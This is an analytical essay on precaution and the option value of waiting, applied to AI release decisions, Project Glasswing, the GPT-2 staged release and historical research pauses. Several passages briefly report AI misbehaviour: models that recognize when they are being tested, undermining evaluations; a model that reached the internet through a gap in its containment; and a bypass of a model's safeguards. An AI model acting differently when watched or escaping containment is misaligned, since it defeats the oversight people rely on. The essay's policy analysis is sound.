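The second effect is stronger only if P > 2A. Here A measures people's dislike of risk, and P, called prudence, measures how much they save against an uncertain future. In a common family of preferences, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

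Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could later remove the toxic material, and to less than 2 when they could not. With γ at 2, the effects of better information and irreversibility worked against each other, so early consumption could rise or fall.

Economists still disagree about how often the exceptions matter. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012), consider the economic basis for extra caution weak. Narain and colleagues argued earlier that the conditions in the 2000 paper are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute does not affect all-or-nothing choices, for which the 1974 result holds. Publishing a model's files is usually all-or-nothing, so the prospect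 of learning more strengthens the case for holding back.

### When the restriction is hard to undo

Arrow and Fisher's planner keeps the choice open by doing nothing. Fisher and Hanemann studied lakes, where doing nothing can be the irreversible step. Sewage feeds algae, and trout die out. Even if the town later cleans the water, another species may have taken the trout's place for good. A town that builds a treatment plant and then learns the lake was safe can go back to discharging sewage, so early action keeps more choices open. But the economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that the town can't get back the money it spent on the plant, which weakens this argument.

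A restriction can be hard to undo, and that can make it better to wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A law against it would do 20 units of good if the danger is real and 5 units of harm if it is not, so passing it now is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5. If the legislature waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and can pass the law only if it is. The delay would reduce the law's benefit from 20 to 16, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. The legislature should therefore wait, even though passing the law looks like the cautious choice. But if it could repeal the law after a year, reducing the harm from a false alarm to 1, passing the law now would be worth 5.3, which is more than waiting.

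The same comparison applies to laws that loosen control. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have been unlikely either to reverse the ban or to replace state rules with federal ones.

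Which step is harder to undo depends on the case. For climate change, *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* compares the damage from emissions with the cost of over-cautious policies, and finds that the irreversibility of the damage matters more in most of the cases it examines.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to find the right moment to act. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended policies that are cheap to correct when they turn out to be wrong.

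*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the internet as an example of addressing security late. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were warning about computer security by 1976, but in 1988 a program that a graduate student meant only to count connected machines spread out of control and infected 5–10% of them within a day. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. The example is persuasive evidence that waiting makes repairs harder, but a more tightly controlled network might also have grown more slowly, and nobody can measure what people would have lost as a result.

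*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a similar problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The word "entrench" implies that governments may also be unable to remove them.

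In Collingridge's account, people learn more about a technology as it spreads, but AI may change before they have finished learning about it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often recognize when someone is testing them. An official considering a year-long study of AI should ask whether the results will still apply to the models in use when it ends.

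### Preparing before the answer arrives

Winter and Bullock want governments to use the waiting time to prepare. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but greatly increase their ability to regulate it well later. The strategy rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
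- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A dual-use technology of that importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The last assumption is the main reason not to wait passively, because preparation shortens the response time. In the earlier example, a protective measure took nine months. If preparation cut that to five, an official could spend three months on a study and still have protection in place by month eight, a month sooner than an unprepared official who acted at once.

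Winter and Bullock recommend that companies report their safety tests to the government, that independent auditors check the companies, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. They also want governments to test models themselves, help protect the models from theft, and recruit experts, perhaps including a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency. Some of this would require very little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a US reporting rule, which the government proposed and later abandoned, would have had about five companies each send an email every few months.

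They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a named event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill passed by the legislature in 2024, covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was based on had apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but if it had taken effect, changing the threshold would have required a new law.

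Winter and Bullock accept the risk that agencies with new powers will look for reasons to use them, but argue that elected officials can supervise the agencies and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn them against its opponents. This fear is reasonable, but without such powers a government might discover a serious danger and have no legal way to stop it. A narrow if-then law could provide one if the legislature debated both the power and its trigger in advance.

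Their argument about money is less convincing. They say governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of some benefit would repay the cost many times over. With stakes that large, the same reasoning would justify nearly any program, including ones that compete for the same experts. Most of their recommendations are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

Newsom had asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to consider possible harms as well as those that have already happened. People can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode, and lawmakers can also learn from simulations, deliberate attacks on a system by testers, and the history of other technologies. The focus should be on "marginal risk", the risk AI adds to that of existing tools such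 as search engines, which is close to what this account calls uplift.

Where evidence is missing, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce it, such as requirements to publish safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They cite a 2024 index in which major AI developers averaged only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. California and New York have since passed laws requiring leading developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

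Officials should also check who is asking them to wait. Tobacco companies funded organizations that called for more research on smoking, even though the companies' own studies had already confirmed the harm. Independent checks make this tactic harder to use. Incident reporting works well for frequent, small harms, but the first report of an engineered epidemic would come after the disease had begun to spread.

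### Questions that waiting cannot answer

Some harms appear only when people use a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), shows that having to learn about harms from real use generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible.

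The release example shows how much reversibility matters. If the official could withdraw a harmful technology quickly enough to keep the loss below 18, releasing it now would be worth more than 9 − 1.8 = 7.2, and so would be better than waiting a year, even if the year were certain to reveal the truth. Gans's argument is much weaker when the loss is 60 and nobody can undo it.

Some options fall between full release and waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about the risks over time, adoption should start slowly and speed up. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning from use with learning as time passes, and points out that learning from use risks irreversibly expanding a dangerous technology, while waiting to learn delays the technology's benefits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends that a company learn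 from a trial before it commits.

Suppose the official allows a trial with 5% of users, and harm is proportional to the number of users. A harmful technology would do 3 units of harm instead of 60. If the trial revealed within a year whether the technology was harmful, it would be worth about 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 3 = 6.9, nearly as much as a perfect study. But a single user of a dual-use tool may do all the damage. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected firms could show how well defenders used the model, but not what criminals would do with it.

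Other studies are dangerous in themselves. In 2011, two research teams trying to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could cause a pandemic created versions that spread through the air between ferrets. The experiments answered part of the question, but they created viruses that might escape, and publishing the methods could help someone else make them. Officials should include the expected loss from such dangers in a study's cost. In the restriction example, a 1 in 100 chance of the study causing the $30 billion loss would add $0.3 billion to its $0.1 billion cost. The range of probabilities at which studying first makes sense would shrink from 2.0–34.1% to 3.1–27.3%. Using a harmless substitute avoids much of this danger, provided the substitute is realistic enough to answer the question.

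### What a decision to wait must state

An official who decides to wait should state the question to be answered, the study that will address it, the deadline for an answer, and the protections that will apply until then. The question has to be one whose answer would change what the official does. It also has to be specific enough to test, such as "Can someone without training use this model to break into a bank that has installed every available update?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" The official should also state who will carry out the study and how likely it is to produce an answer in time.

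Without a deadline, a series of reasonable delays can use up the entire benefit. After one year without an answer, the release in the example is worth only 1.2, and a second year of study is worthwhile if it has more than about a 22% chance of settling the question. After two years without an answer, releasing on the original odds has a negative value, so even a tiny chance of an answer makes waiting again the better choice. Five years of waiting would leave no benefit. Whoever decides to wait should therefore state in advance what will happen if the deadline arrives and the study has found nothing.

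Interim protection guards against harm that could occur before the answer is known. The space agencies that postponed a decision on asteroid 2024 YR4 didn't need it, because any impact was years away. The EPA needed it during its nine-year wait for a thyroid study of the weedkiller DCPA, because farmers kept using the chemical.

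## Choosing a measure that fits the risk

An official who wants protection, either permanently or only until a study ends, can choose among measures that vary widely in severity. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | What it buys | Who bears the burden | How easily officials can undo it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Earlier notice of misuse | Developers who must report, and users who lose some privacy | At any time | A plausible way for harm to occur |
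| Private warning to defenders | Time for repairs before attackers learn of a weakness | The defenders, and anyone left off the list | Nobody can unsay it, but a false alarm costs little | A weakness specific enough to repair |
| Public advice | Protection for people whom nobody can reach privately | Everyone who follows the advice | Easily, though people may trust the next warning less | Steps that ordinary people can take, and reason to think the news will help defenders more than attackers |
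| Staged or restricted access | A head start for defenders, and a chance to watch early use | The developer, and legitimate users outside the chosen group | Widening access is easy, but nobody can recall published files | Tests that show real uplift, and defenders who can use the time |
| Temporary pause | Time to study or repair before the danger grows | Developers, researchers and people who would have benefited | Easily, if it expires by itself | A danger likely to arrive before the study or repair is complete |
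| Licensing | Lasting control over who may make or use the technology | Every applicant, especially small ones | Slowly, because it usually takes a new law | A lasting danger, and criteria that separate safe applicants from unsafe ones |
| Ban | An end to lawful supply | Everyone with a good use for the technology | Slowly, and skilled people may have left the field by then | Strong evidence that harm outweighs benefit in almost every use, and a realistic way to enforce the ban |

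The order is only rough. A three-day ban may burden people less than a licence they need for the rest of their careers.

Officials should compare each measure with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing. The restriction in the earlier example cost $2 billion, averted a loss of $30 billion, and was worth imposing above a probability of 6.7%. Suppose that a private warning costing $10 million would avert 40% of the same loss, or $12 billion. Once officials have given the warning, the restriction can avert only the other $18 billion, so it is worth adding only if the probability is above 2/18, or 11.1%. At a probability of 8%, the warning alone gains $0.95 billion on average, the restriction alone gains $0.4 billion, and using both gains $0.39 billion. An official who compared the restriction only with doing nothing would impose it and gain $0.55 billion less on average than by giving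 the warning alone.

Software companies use private warnings first, then public advice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention in which people who discover a flaw keep it from the public for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw either. Anthropic cut its own period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, it did so because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

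### The European Commission's six tests

In February 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how to use the precautionary principle. It left the choice of measure to decision-makers but said that whatever they chose should meet six tests:

- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that officials have chosen, and should not aim at zero risk.
- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable cases alike.
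- Consistency: the measure should resemble those that officials already use in similar fields.
- Costs and benefits: officials should compare acting with not acting, and include effects that have no price.
- Review: officials should revise the measure as evidence comes in, and keep it only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high to accept.
- Responsibility for evidence: officials should be able to say who must produce the missing evidence.

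A US government order of June 2026 is a good test case. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to ordinary users. Three days later the government used export controls to forbid any foreign national, inside or outside the country, to use Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had used the method to find a few minor flaws that were already known.

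On this account, the directive fails the test of proportionality. It took a product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass, when the government could first have told the company to block it. The directive also does badly on non-discrimination. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass, yet the directive did not cover them. On consistency, Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. And because the letter did not describe the danger, nobody outside the government could weigh the directive's benefits against its drawbacks.

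The government did better on review. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It was unclear who had to provide the evidence. The Commission accepts that producers should have to prove safety where the law requires approval before sale, as it does for medicines and pesticides. The United States had no such approval process for AI models, so Anthropic had to answer a concern that officials had explained only verbally.

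Most of these facts come from the company, and officials may have known things they could not reveal. They could still have acted just as fast with a better order, one that gave Anthropic a few days to block the bypass, applied to every model with the same weakness, and expired after 30 days unless renewed.

The Commission's tests share a weakness with Steel's version of precaution. Officials judge proportionality against a level of protection they choose themselves, so a government that chooses an extreme level can call almost any measure proportionate.

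### Whether AI justifies extraordinary measures

The June directive is part of a wider dispute about whether AI is unusual enough to need unusual powers. In 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would resemble those of electricity, cars and the internet. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls their essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI. He agrees that it fits much of the evidence so far, since US unemployment is below 5% and employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

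But Thompson asks what happens if they are wrong. Once AI can write its own code, each model might build a better one, and terrifying abilities could appear faster than governments and laws could adapt. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%. The first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Cars changed the world too, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He concludes that AI is abnormal in this sense, so he can understand a plan for "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

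Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They agree that criminals will misuse AI, but they want governments to avoid extraordinary interventions, which they recognize by three marks:

- The intervention acts on harm that people anticipate, without evidence that it has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
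- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention needs a stronger justification if it has more of these marks or if a milder alternative exists. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary safety testing before release as fairly mild and US export controls on chips as modest. The June directive had all three marks.

Their main objection is that such restrictions would work only if governments went much further. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic techniques are well known, and the public can use models that are "at most a few months, not years" behind the best. A government that wanted to hold back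 dangerous abilities for longer would have to restrict downloadable models, then restrict paid access to capable ones, and finally license every release.

Kapoor and Narayanan think extraordinary measures against AI would turn into permanent control over what people may build and publish, because AI will not be the last dual-use digital technology. They therefore ask anyone who wants such measures to say where they would stop. Earlier attempts at control went too far at first. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that initially would have criminalized distributing bomb-making instructions online, though the version that passed was narrower. The government also eventually rolled back its 1990s encryption controls.

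They recommend resilience instead, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, people made software more secure rather than restricting computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and patched their software faster. For years, programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails, have been better than any human at finding certain flaws. They are free to download, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. Against biological attacks, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

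Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that relying on resilience will be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and governments have done little to prepare. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government manages badly, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. But a restriction is a single barrier, which fails all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models. A country that has neglected its other defences will then suffer more.

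Kapoor and Narayanan make the stronger argument about permanent control. Thompson's fear of self-improving AI is a reason to prepare for surprises, but it doesn't make the software easier to contain. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to show how quickly cost barriers disappear. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They concluded that society should adapt by making misuse harder, blocking it when it occurs and repairing the damage afterwards. They still wanted controls on AI as well, because even a good defence takes time to build.

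### What a few months can be worth

The objection that restricting access gains only "a few months" is weaker than it sounds, because resilience, like any other protection, takes time to work, and restricted access can provide some of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare and that limits on access might help in the short run.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how long defenders have before open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and strip out its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

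The value of those months depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose a company has 200 serious flaws and fixes 50 a month. If attackers get the same tool on the first day, they can exploit 200 flaws in the first month, then 150, 100 and 50, a total of 500 flaw-months of exposure. With a two-month head start, the company has only 100 flaws left when the attackers arrive, and its exposure falls to 150 flaw-months, a cut of 70%. If the company fixed only 10 flaws a month, even a four-month head start would leave it with 160 flaws and cut its exposure by only about 35%.

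### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried restricted access in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

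OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to look for evidence. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for the version published in May. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. All of this concerned what people could do with the model, and when OpenAI released the full version, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

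By then the restriction no longer kept the capability from anyone determined to get it, because in August two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a mild response to an exaggerated fear. The company acted on anticipated harm, but it was restricting its own product, the delay was short, and it could look for trouble after each smaller release before making the next. Critics at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping other researchers from checking its work. The delay was also of limited use to defenders, who could study detection but had no patch that would protect readers from false news.

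### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Defenders had far more to do in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), and about 50 organizations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, so other defenders could not learn from them. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule a month after the launch.

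Officials wanted defenders to move quickly but worried about who had access to the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described a "critical window to build resilience". By then, the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Restricting the model to fewer users would have made theft or misuse less likely, but it would have left more organizations unable to use the model to search their own software for flaws.

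The early results were strong where companies could repair their own code. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Results were much worse for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

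The backlog grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's figures for 2 November but only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. The researcher called this "a staggering failure". That judgement is too harsh, because most of the findings were unchecked. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

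A fairer comparison uses only the flaws in open-source software that maintainers knew about. By the figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), maintainers had fixed roughly 4% of about 5,100 such flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later, higher count of 629 confirmed patches, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that both counts leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

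Some of the reports were also poor. As of May, reviewers had confirmed that 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they checked were real flaws. In November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said that 19 of the first 34 reports he examined were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor. A likely reason is that Anthropic had begun to let maintainers check findings themselves, and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked.

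How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model. Axios reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months.

| When, in 2026 | Comparable model | Who could use it | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April, when AISI published its tests | GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | The public, with strict safeguards, and vetted defenders, with fewer | About three weeks |
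| 9 June | Fable 5, from Anthropic | The public, with safeguards | Nine weeks |
| Around September | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | Anyone, with no safeguards that users could not remove | About five months |

GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. By July, four public closed models had completed the same attack at least once, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer was about to publish its files, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. Criminals who could not get past safeguards had to wait the longest, until GLM-5.3. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months was therefore about right.

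It is harder to judge whether the restriction prevented much harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That may be because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders fixed them in time.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become freely available in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had changed. Then came "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, along with a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

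His comparison had a problem even before October. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months using Mythos and similar models to find and repair software flaws. Nobody had yet searched software this way in April, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened after an open release in April.

On balance, the restriction was worthwhile. Anthropic limited access to its own product, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, and other companies' safeguarded models were available to the public within weeks. The partners that could patch their own code used the time well. Open-source maintainers were like the slow company in the worked example, and paying people to check and fix flaws would have protected them more than another month of restricted access.

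## Pausing work, and deciding when to resume

Project Glasswing gave a few chosen users access to a powerful model while everyone else waited. A pause instead stops the risky work itself, usually to make time for a study or a repair. Someone must then decide when to resume, and if nobody has settled beforehand what would justify it, both opponents of the work and people whose careers or profits depend on it can always find a reason for the decision they prefer.

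The table compares five pauses, or calls for one, in four fields.

| | What people knew | Who decided | What it was for | What ended it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Plausible hazards, almost no data | Scientists in the field | Time to assess the hazards and agree on precautions | Agreement on precautions matched to the estimated risk | Seven months' delay to a few kinds of experiment |
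| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | Two teams had already made altered viruses | 39 influenza researchers | Time for public debate and new rules | An announcement by the researchers | A year's delay, instead of the 60 days planned |
| US funding for some virus research, 2014–17 | Recent laboratory accidents, but poor data on how often they happen | The White House | Time to compare risks and benefits | A new review procedure | Up to three years' delay to about 20 projects |
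| Mirror life, since 2024 | A severe danger in theory, at least ten years away | 38 scientists made the call, with no power to enforce it | To stop anyone from creating a mirror organism | Nothing so far | Possible future uses in medicine and industry |
| OpenAI, September–October 2026 | A model had reached the internet through a gap in its containment | The company | Time to close the gap and test the defences | The company's judgment that it had done so | Eleven days' work on its best models |

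### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment.

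In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted they had little evidence of actual danger. They kept the request narrow and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

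About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger, but they thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

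The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Researchers then tested the fears behind them. They found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonized the human gut poorly. In a high-containment laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. NIH began to loosen the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

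Of the five examples, the recombinant DNA guidelines best show how to end a restriction. The fears were specific enough to test, and scientists could test them without endangering the public, so those who wanted looser rules had a reason to produce the evidence. It also helped that NIH could revise its own guidelines. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, and a statute would have been much harder to relax as the evidence came in.

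The guidelines still burdened some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find the required level of containment. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole affair.

Critics have objected that the Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The organizers kept both off the agenda so that participants could agree on laboratory safety in a few days. Senator Edward Kennedy also complained that scientists had made public policy in private. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then secretly building a program to use the new genetics in weapons. A longer agenda would probably not have stopped that program, and it might have prevented any agreement on safety. But Asilomar dealt only with accidents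 by well-meaning scientists, so its success gives little reason to think that a voluntary pause would restrain people who intend harm.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Influenza researchers tried a similar pause after experiments in 2011 made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 of them announced they would stop such work for 60 days, to give governments time to review it and scientists time to explain its benefits. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers said it had achieved its aims in some countries and nearly achieved them in others, although those who depended on US funding still had to wait for new American rules.

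The researchers had not specified what findings would make them abandon the work or resume it. They had set out to hold a discussion, and they would decide when there had been enough. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did little to settle whether the experiments were worth their risks.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories that summer. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

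During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its analysts found little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so the probability of an accident was hard to estimate. When the pause ended in December 2017, the government had a procedure for a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding decisions. That can be a reasonable way to end a pause, because a panel can reject dangerous projects and allow safe ones, but its members may still disagree about which projects are dangerous.

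In May 2024 the government issued a policy that covered more pathogens and gave research institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, at least until the new policy was ready. NIH then suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

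The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a new policy, and researchers were still waiting for one at the start of 2026. The order set a deadline for officials but no end date for the suspension, so officials faced no consequences for missing the deadline, and the research stayed paused. The 2014 pause also had no end date, but it covered only three groups of viruses. The 2025 definition was so broad that people who studied ordinary diseases could not easily tell whether it applied to them.

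### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life builds its proteins only from left-handed parts and its DNA only from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of mirror-image DNA.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Most food has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but the scientists pointed out that it might not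 starve, because some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can grow on them.

The scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria judged that making one was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, which made the warning notable. They recommended that nobody pursue the goal, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that mirror life would not be extremely dangerous. Their report ran to about 300 pages, so other specialists could check each step of the argument.

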